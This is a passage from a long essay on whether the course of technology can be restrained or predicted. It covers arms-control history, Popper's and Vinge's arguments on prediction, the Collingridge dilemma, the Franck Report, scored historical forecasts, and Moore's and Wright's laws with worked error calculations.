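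Missile defence comes fairly close to refuting the rule. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on systems for shooting down each other's nuclear missiles. A working shield would have let its owner attack with much less fear of retaliation, an advantage about as decisive as any in war. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But it is doubtful that either side could have built a reliable shield, and the other could have responded with more missiles at lower cost. A defender of the rule can therefore reasonably say that the advantage was never available. The restraint was not permanent either, since in 2025 the United States announced plans for a much larger defence, including interceptors in space.

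The history of biological weapons shows that a state can give up a weapon, but also that a treaty may not stop other states from building it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, which it was able to do partly because it had nuclear weapons. A treaty banning them took effect in 1975, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

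None of these cases clearly refutes the rule, but very few test it, because technologies that are feasible, decisive, irreplaceable and within reach of several rivals are rare. Of the four cases, only nuclear weapons come close to meeting those conditions, and the first state to build them was at war and feared that Germany would build them first. Maas lists different conditions that seem to have helped restraint, including a long and uncertain path to any benefit, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge and public dislike of the technology. Maas thinks AI mostly lacks these conditions.

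### When a delay is enough

Preventing a technology for good is much harder than delaying it, because the restraint has to hold every year. If the restraint has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of lasting thirty years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. The thirty years without a cloned child therefore don't show that one will never be born. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%.

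But a delay can be enough if something useful happens in the meantime. A pause that stops everything equally mostly postpones the problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone builds a dangerous technology and a 5% chance that someone finds a good defence against it. The defence then comes in an earlier year than the danger only 17% of the time. If restraint cuts the yearly chance of the danger to 5% and leaves work on the defence alone, this rises to 49%. If restraint also cuts the yearly chance of the defence to a quarter of what it was, or 1.25%, the figure is 19%, hardly better than with no restraint.

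Delaying a technology can help if, in the meantime, rivals reach an agreement, the reason for building it disappears, or someone develops a technical defence. During the Second World War, the German government did not believe that an atomic bomb was feasible enough to justify an effort on the American scale. Its decision had nothing to do with caution, but it left Germany without a bomb when it surrendered in May 1945. A delay of a few years was enough to decide which side got the weapon first, though it did not prevent the weapon from being built.

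## Arguments about what can and cannot be predicted

People can delay a dangerous technology, or build a defence in time, only if they foresee the danger. Heilbroner and Ellul disagreed about how far anyone can foresee technology, and the philosopher Karl Popper believed he could settle the question by logic.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to find laws of historical development and foretell the future from them. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted all of them at once. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the five steps:

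1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births. Marx's case is odder because he himself supplied some of the knowledge that could undermine his prediction. Capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices to prevent it.

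Popper's reason for the second step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with an imagined Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. By explaining the rim, spokes and axle, the first person invents it. Popper admitted that his reason was not a logical proof, but said he had given one elsewhere. naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes that proof's conclusion that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

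Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but the definition does not establish that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell students they are bound to get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. This criticism of the logic is fair, but the article also accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very probably influence history.

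A more serious problem is that the second step rules out less than it seems to. It rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but it does not rule out knowing its field. For example, some people foresaw television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to build one.

Physical limits can also be known before the inventions they apply to exist. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/800, or 62.5%, of that heat into work. This limit follows from thermodynamics, so it applies even to engines nobody has designed yet.

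The rate of discovery is often predictable too, for a while. Someone could have used past deposits in the protein database to estimate fairly well how many structures biologists would add the next year, without knowing the shape of any of them. But such forecasts can fail, as Jordan (1963) explains in *Philosophy and Ideology*, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and forecasters can never be sure they know all of those conditions. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind released predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as biologists had deposited in the previous fifty years.

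Popper thought his argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He accepted conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what will happen if stated conditions hold. His argument therefore doesn't rule out the theory of competitive selection, as long as its defenders state its conditions, such as that rivals have no enforceable agreement. The claim that the future of AI is already determined is the kind of prophecy he was attacking.

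### Predicting a stronger mind

Vinge's argument against prediction concerns minds greater than our own. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led so soon to something unknowable. When he himself proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

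Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a more exact version, using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a weaker player cannot fully predict a stronger one.

A weaker chess player can often predict who will win without being able to predict the stronger player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a city you don't know. You can't guess the next turn, but you can be confident of where the drive will end. He cannot guess Kasparov's moves either, but he expects the game to end in one of the enormous number of positions where Kasparov has won. That prediction is very vague about the board, but a draw or a loss would prove it wrong.

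*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the same subject, compares Deep Blue with a program that moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. The random program picks each move with that same 5% chance. Your predictions for the next move would be identical for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random one. A strange move is probably a good one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if the random program does.

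This reply to Vinge works only if we know what the stronger mind wants. We know that Kasparov wants to win at chess and that the friend wants you to catch your flight. If the friend secretly wanted you to miss it, his skill as a driver would make that more likely. Even when we know the goal, we can predict only things that affect it. We can predict that Kasparov will win but not which pawns will be left on the board, because he doesn't care which ones are. If a very capable AI had goals that had little to do with people, what happened to people might be as hard to predict as which pawns are left.

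A forecaster who doesn't know a capable agent's final aim can still predict some of its behavior. Many different goals require energy and materials, so the forecaster can expect the agent to seek them. Similarly, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for.

Chess has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside a game, a stronger mind may have options that a weaker one does not know exist. This makes it harder to predict how the stronger mind would win, but if anything makes it more likely to win. If several minds of about equal strength wanted different things, even the winner would be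 hard to predict.

Vinge later softened his claim. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) held only that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In a message to the same list, also titled *Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge also ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a very sudden arrival first and a future with no singularity second, in which people never learn to manage the complex software it would require.

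*Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply to Vinge. Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable in the strong sense. He pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another. Vinge's own hope that people could set good initial conditions therefore requires the world after the singularity to be at least partly predictable.

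### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, is about the problem of timing that Hughes's and Winner's accounts imply. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

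To control a technology, people need both the power to change it and some idea of what the change will do. Collingridge thought they usually have only one at a time. A government in 1900 could easily have reshaped the car industry, but few people could have predicted the suburbs and supermarkets that now depend on cars.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, people have managed risks better when they understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new. They have also managed them better when they could build precautions into equipment and official routines, or when the danger came from research rather than products in use. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, with harm that depends on how society reacts, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities,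 of which AI is a clear example.

Sometimes people foresee the harm and go ahead anyway. In 1925, two years after leaded petrol went on sale, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would slowly poison the public. Drivers went on using it for decades, partly because the findings of one dominant expert, Robert Kehoe, led to a mistaken safety limit for lead. Countries began phasing it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

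Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, and Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes it in detail. He wanted people to keep several options open, go on looking for mistakes after a technology is in use, and prefer many small units to a few huge ones. He was wary of anything that takes a long time to build, costs a lot up front and needs special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

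Collingridge also described how a forecast can make itself come true. Planners who fear a shortage of electricity assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast looks correct. He called this the hedging circle. The reverse happened to Marx, whose readers could act to prevent what he predicted.

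Being able to correct a decision usually costs something. Suppose one large power station costs 100, and a group of small ones with the same output costs 120. If the decision turns out to be a mistake, putting it right costs another 80 for the large station but only 10 for the small ones. If p is the probability of a mistake, the expected costs are

large: 100 + 80p

small: 120 + 10p

The small stations are cheaper on average if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Collingridge thought people often know too little about a new technology to put a number on p. But they may still be able to judge whether p is above or below 29%, which is much easier.

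Collingridge's remedy works only if people can correct mistakes faster than the damage grows. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a house warm without a weather forecast only if the heating warms the house faster than it loses heat. Vinge thought that the greatest changes might follow the first superhuman intelligence within "a month or two (or a day or two)", which would leave no time for correction. Collingridge also recognised that competition narrows the options, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not saying who should count as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence it.

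### Expecting a surprise without knowing which

People can sometimes be confident that something unexpected will happen without knowing what. Suppose 20 different surprises could upset a plan over the next decade, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%. On average two will happen, though any particular one is unlikely.

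The same arithmetic counts against detailed forecasts. A scenario with 20 independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of happening exactly as written.

The 88% depends heavily on the surprises being independent. Suppose instead that a common cause, such as a war, could make many of them more likely at once. Say there is a 25% chance of a turbulent decade, in which each surprise has a 34% chance, and a 75% chance of a calm one, in which each has a 2% chance. Each surprise still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.10. The table compares this with the independent case and with the extreme case in which all 20 happen together or not at all.

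| How the 20 surprises are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88% | 4% |
| Likelier in a turbulent decade | 50% | 22% |
| All or none | 10% | 10% |

A common cause makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but also more likely that many things go wrong at once. Someone who assumed the events were independent would overestimate the chance of at least one surprise and underestimate the chance of five. Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one event if the events tend to exclude each other, as in an election where each of 20 candidates may be unlikely to win but one of them will.

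People's opinions about separate events can be correlated even if the events are independent. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that people who give similar answers to many separate questions about disaster may be expressing one general level of pessimism. If so, twenty of their answers provide little more evidence than one.

The calculation also shows only that the future will differ from the plan, not what kind of future it will be. To predict that, a forecaster needs a reason to think that most possible surprises push in the same direction, or that the outcome will be similar whichever ones happen.

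Pinball is an example of the latter. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a bumper. Nobody can predict the path beyond that point, but the ball still ends up at the bottom because the table slopes. The theory of competitive selection implies that the history of technology has a predictable direction too. If the theory is right, we can expect an advantageous technology to spread without knowing who will invent it or how.

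### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test, a committee of seven scientists at the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory tried to foresee what the bomb would lead to. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the effort to a briefing that the physicist Arthur Compton gave the laboratory's staff on 2 June, and the committee's report is dated nine days later, 11 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned the government that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon.

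The committee reached this conclusion by ruling out other ways the United States might have stayed safe. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics. Controlling the uranium supply would fail too. The committee did not know how much uranium the Soviet Union had, but thought it very unlikely that a country with a fifth of the world's land would have no large deposits. Greater industrial strength would give America more bombs, but this might only tempt a frightened enemy to strike first.

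| What the committee expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| An arms race, unless there was effective international control | Talks on international control failed, and the race took place |
| Rivals need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 |
| Rivals need eight or ten years to draw even | In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200 |
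| In ten years, a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The first test reached that within weeks, and a 1954 hydrogen bomb equalled 15 million tons |
| The race would probably lead to war | No nuclear war has happened so far |
| Without an agreement, only scattering cities and industry could protect America | The United States relied mainly on the threat of retaliation |

The committee got the most important points right: that there would be a race, what might have prevented it, and roughly how soon it would produce a second nuclear power. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. But the committee could say little about the race itself. Their report does not mention hydrogen bombs or long-range missiles, which made scattering the population far less useful as a defense. It does not mention spies either, although Klaus Fuchs was passing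 the bomb's design to the Soviet Union that same month. This omission did not make the forecast wrong, because Soviet scientists could probably have built a bomb without his help, if somewhat later.

The expectation of war is harder to judge. Eighty years without a nuclear war could mean that the committee underestimated the fear of retaliation, or that the world has been lucky. The Franck Report is also famous partly because so much of it came true, which makes it poor evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

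The scientists foresaw the arms race but could not control it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it in war. If an agreement seemed unlikely, they thought it might be better to delay even the demonstration, so that the race would start later. The government did neither, and officials later blacked out some sentences in their report.

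### When a broad forecast is worth having

A forecaster can make almost any prediction hard to get wrong by making it vaguer. If Franck and colleagues had written only that atomic energy would change world politics, they would have been right, but nobody could have used the prediction to decide how to reveal the bomb. Saying only that the future is uncertain is no more useful. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) rejects determinism but also finds it unsatisfying to declare that "any future is possible". She prefers to ask which futures a technology makes more or less likely.

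Even a precise probability can be useless if it doesn't affect what anyone should do. Suppose a precaution costs $10 and would prevent a loss of $100. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 10%. A forecast that raises the estimate from 5% to 15% therefore changes the decision, even though the loss is still unlikely, while one that raises it from 30% to 60% doesn't, because the precaution was already worthwhile.

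A useful broad forecast should therefore come with answers to four questions:

1. What would prove it wrong, and by when?
2. What conditions does it depend on, and how likely is it if they hold?
3. Would a well-informed person who had not heard the argument have expected something else?
4. What should somebody do differently if they believe it?

The Franck Report does well on this test. If no rival had built a bomb by 1955, the committee would have been clearly wrong. It named the condition, an international agreement, but gave no probabilities. Groves expected something very different, and the difference mattered because the United States needed an agreement much more urgently if its monopoly would last four years rather than twenty.

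Many economists would dispute the prediction that people will eventually automate all work, and workers who believed it might save more. But the prediction cannot be proved wrong, because it gives no date and its defenders can always answer that the time has not yet come.

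## How forecasts of technology have turned out

Many old forecasts give a date, so researchers have been able to check them. Their results test Heilbroner's claim that scientists could say in general terms what technology would be able to do in 25 or 50 years.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century in *The Year 2000*, a famous book of professional futurism. Albright (2002) assessed the list after the century ended, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better,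 and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

The experts gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because its main trends were already visible in 1967. As components got cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, and their work made the components cheaper still.

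Kahn and Wiener expected about twice the 45% accuracy they achieved. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. That statement could be read loosely, but Muehlhauser points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on these at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the first hundred were likelier than all of these, they must have given each of the hundred more than 83%.

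Some forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with ignorance of the technology. The United States carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 to find out whether explosions could dig canals or free natural gas, and the Soviet Union set off more than 100 for similar purposes. The explosions broke rock and released gas, but the gas was radioactive, the public objected, and the American programme ended. Someone who understood the physics perfectly could still have got this forecast wrong by misjudging what the public would accept.

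### Three science-fiction writers

Famous forecasts, like the Franck Report's, may be famous because they were right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this bias by choosing people who were famous for something other than their forecasts. In 2022 he had the research group Arb score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction.

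Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, and Arb usually gave those the average horizon of the same forecaster's dated predictions. The table shows how many were correct out of those Arb could call correct or incorrect. A "difficult" prediction is one the scorers thought went well beyond the trends or accepted view of its time.

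| | All predictions | About technical capability only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The three writers together got 44% of their predictions right. Arb marked 69 predictions as ambiguous or near misses. The rate would be 37% if all of those were counted as wrong and 52% if all were counted as right.

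In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. He also expected only unmanned ships to have landed on Mars by then, with a manned expedition in preparation. But he thought cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, and he expected robot explorers "all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein did worst, and Karnofsky found that many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that nobody would travel through time.

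All three were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than what would happen once machines entered the economy or culture. They got 110 of 216 predictions about technical capability right (51%), and 61 of 173 other predictions (35%). This fits the evidence from separate societies, where the uses of an invention varied more than its basic function.

Karnofsky calls the record "fine". He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want long-range forecasts to look good. However, he published the predictions, and Arb offered to pay readers for corrections. Arb had marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, but agreed to downgrade it after a reader complained.

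The larger problem is that nobody knows what score to expect. Getting half right is impressive if informed people at the time would have given each prediction a 10% chance, but poor if they would have given it 90%. Arb tried to address this by rating the predictions' difficulty, but its scorers did so decades later, knowing what had happened.

Scoring like this may soon take much less work. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to a language model, which extracted 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb had. This was a very small test, but the original project took about eight weeks, so few people have been willing to repeat it for other authors.

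### Method, horizon and precision

The largest scored collections of technology forecasts come from work for the American Department of Defense, which wanted a standard for comparing new forecasting methods. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, its field and the kind of document it appeared in. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons did better than long ones. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

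A larger share of the events the experts predicted eventually happened, although quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robotics, as Albright had for computing, but could not explain the difference from their data.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how the same team extended the work. Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. Much of the variation in success therefore came from chance or from factors they had not measured.

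Overall hit rates differ a lot between collections of forecasts. Karnofsky quotes 76% and 37% for two papers he had not read in full, apparently a study of military forecasts by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti and the one by Fye and colleagues. The gap may reflect how hard the predictions were more than how skilled the forecasters were.

Comparing forecasts that one person made at one time removes some of these differences. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Later scorers found that his predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. This is fairly good evidence that forecasting is harder over longer horizons, although Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were also more ambitious.

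Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn very little from past forecasts of ten years or more. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had no reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. Nobody tried a simple rival method, such as extending the previous trend, on the same questions. He also questions the comparison with random guessing. A random guesser has a 50% chance of being right about whether a president will still be in office next year, but a prediction like "robots will perform surgery by 2005" has no list of alternatives to guess from.

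He adds that forecasters chose their own methods, so a difference in accuracy may not come from the method. People extrapolate trends when they have good data, and things with good data may be easier to predict by any method.

Many forecasts are also too vague to score. In one from 1964, "reliable weather forecasts" were expected between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for "reliable". Muehlhauser contrasts these with forecasts of a specific quantity in a specific year, some of which were close. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast of carbon dioxide in the air was 380 parts per million, and the actual figure was about 370.

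A forecast that gives a number can still be ambiguous. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel economy of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. New cars in 2000 averaged about 28.5, while all cars on the road averaged about 22, so whether the forecast was right depends on which cars it covered.

Precise forecasts can also fail badly. One forecast from 1967 was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The first figure makes sense only for nuclear power, and by 2000 the Community's six founding members had about 90,000 megawatts of it. Engineers could have built more reactors, as France did, but Italy had closed all of its own after a 1987 referendum.

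### The technician and the bureaucrat

In 1967, Heilbroner wrote that nobody could say whether the society of the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but that it would certainly bring "the technician and the bureaucrat". In the same passage, he considered society fifty years ahead. He gave no numbers, so any check of his forecast is rough.

The predicted rise of the technician clearly happened. Professional and technical workers and managers together made up about a quarter of employed Americans around 1970 and over 40% in the early 2020s, though statisticians changed the categories in between. The record on bureaucrats is more mixed. The number of managers grew, but clerical workers fell from about 17% of the workforce to little more than 10%, partly because computers took over their filing and typing.

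Heilbroner was also right that this would not depend on politics. The Soviet Union collapsed, but China computerised under a Communist Party that stayed in power. All nine members of the party's top committee from 2002 to 2007 had trained as engineers, so they were both technicians and bureaucrats.

However, Heilbroner was mostly expecting an existing trend to continue. White-collar workers had outnumbered manual workers in the United States since the mid-1950s.

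His riskier forecasts did worse. He thought that society's surrender to market forces was "on the wane", and that technology would push it towards much more organisation and deliberate control. Within fifteen years, the American and British governments were deregulating industries and selling off state companies. He expected technical change not to slow and probably to speed up, but American productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973 and stayed low for two decades. He suggested that automation might drastically reduce working time, but Americans with jobs still work nearly as many hours as they did then.

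Heilbroner's forecasts were most accurate when he reasoned from machines' need for people to design, run and coordinate them. He had warned that knowing a future society's technology might not be enough to describe its politics, and his mistaken forecasts support that warning.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Trend extrapolation did well in the collections of scored forecasts. Researchers can also test it more thoroughly than expert opinion, because they can apply the same rule to old data thousands of times. Most of these tests concern two rules.

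Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B e^(−at)

Here t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and a is the rate of decline.

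Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of making aeroplanes. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

cost = C x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, C is the cost of the first one, and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, a fall of about 20%.

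*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes progress under Moore's law as "inexorable", because cost depends only on the date. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how much people make, so they could speed progress up by making more or slow it down by making less.

Nagy and colleagues tested these and four other rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They chose technologies for which data were available, and the records covered 10 to 39 years. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they fitted each rule to a technology's data from before a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later comparison, again found Wright's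 law only slightly better, and found that the two rules usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

The near-tie has a mathematical explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A e^(gt), where A is production at the start and g is its growth rate. Then e^t is proportional to x^(1/g), and substituting this into Moore's law makes cost proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law with w = a/g. Both rules therefore describe the same data when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for almost all of the 62 technologies.

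The data that make technology look predictable cannot show whether people control its pace. Testing that would require more cases in which production suddenly sped up, slowed down or stopped than Nagy and colleagues had.

### How large the errors get

A trend is more useful if we know how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating Moore's law as a random walk with drift. In this model, cost usually moves in one direction, but each year also brings a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of cost, y, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a constant step. The change in one year is

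y(t) = y(t−1) + d + n(t)

where d is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is the shock in year t. The shocks are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of s. After T more years, the true value will be

y(t+T) = y(t) + dT + (the sum of T future shocks)

The forecaster does not know d and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Those changes contain shocks too, so the estimate is off by the average of m past shocks. The forecast adds T times this estimate to today's value. Subtracting the forecast from the true value leaves

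error = (the sum of T future shocks) − T × (the average of m past shocks)

Each shock has a variance of s², so the sum of T future shocks has a variance of Ts². The average of m past shocks has a variance of s²/m, and multiplying it by T multiplies its variance by T². Past and future shocks are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the error = s²(T + T²/m)

Forecast error has two parts. The first comes from surprises that have not happened yet, and no amount of data can remove it. The second comes from misjudging the trend. It starts small but grows faster, and it becomes the larger part once the forecast horizon, T, is longer than the period of past data, m.

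Suppose s is 0.15, about the figure for solar panels, and the forecaster has 20 yearly changes to work with. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.3375, so the standard deviation is 0.58. Since y is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. If the forecast price is $1, the true price has roughly a two in three chance of being between $0.56 and $1.79. The table gives this factor for other horizons and for a forecaster with only five past changes.

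| Years ahead | Typical error with 20 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 2.6 times | 4.5 times |

A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.8 can still make it fairly clear whether a price will rise or fall. If a price has been falling by about 10% a year, the forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's price. The price would fail to fall only if that forecast were too low by a factor of at least 2.7, which has about a 4% chance in this model.

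Farmer and Lafond tested the theory by hindcasting 53 technologies. They made over 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts. They were somewhat larger than the simple formula implies, because one year of unusually fast progress often follows another, and because forecasters have to estimate s as well as the drift. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, that of solar panels by about 10% and that of American milk by about 2%. Technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically.

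Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Removing them makes sense for studying how technologies improve, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

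Forecasters can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting (2024)*, a review of methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies, whose costs fell faster than both experts and models had predicted.

### Targets and limits in the chip industry

The steady improvement of chips may have several causes, so it doesn't by itself show that nobody is in control. One possibility is physics. Smaller transistors let engineers fit more on a chip, and for decades each transistor also became faster and used less power as it shrank. Other technologies lack this advantage. Coal, for example, costs about as much as it did in 1890 after inflation, largely because people still have to dig it up.

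The industry also used Moore's law to plan its research and development, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the economics of DNA sequencing. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, machines and design software, usually from different companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the rest. From the 1990s until 2016, chip companies published joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the process had to achieve by which year. The forecast came true partly because people organised their work around it, much as the planners Collingridge described made their forecasts of electricity demand come true.

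The article also describes the long trend as a series of S-shaped curves. Each manufacturing technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and another has to replace it. The trend has therefore depended on a series of decisions to pay for very expensive replacements. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which makes it about a thousand times as high after forty years.

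The chip industry could not sustain every trend it wanted. In the mid-2000s, chips began to get too hot for their clock speeds to keep rising, and a shared roadmap could not fix that. Companies kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip. Even with shared targets, the industry could not easily have chosen to go at half the speed, because each company expected its rivals to meet the published dates and tried to finish earlier.

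### Solar power

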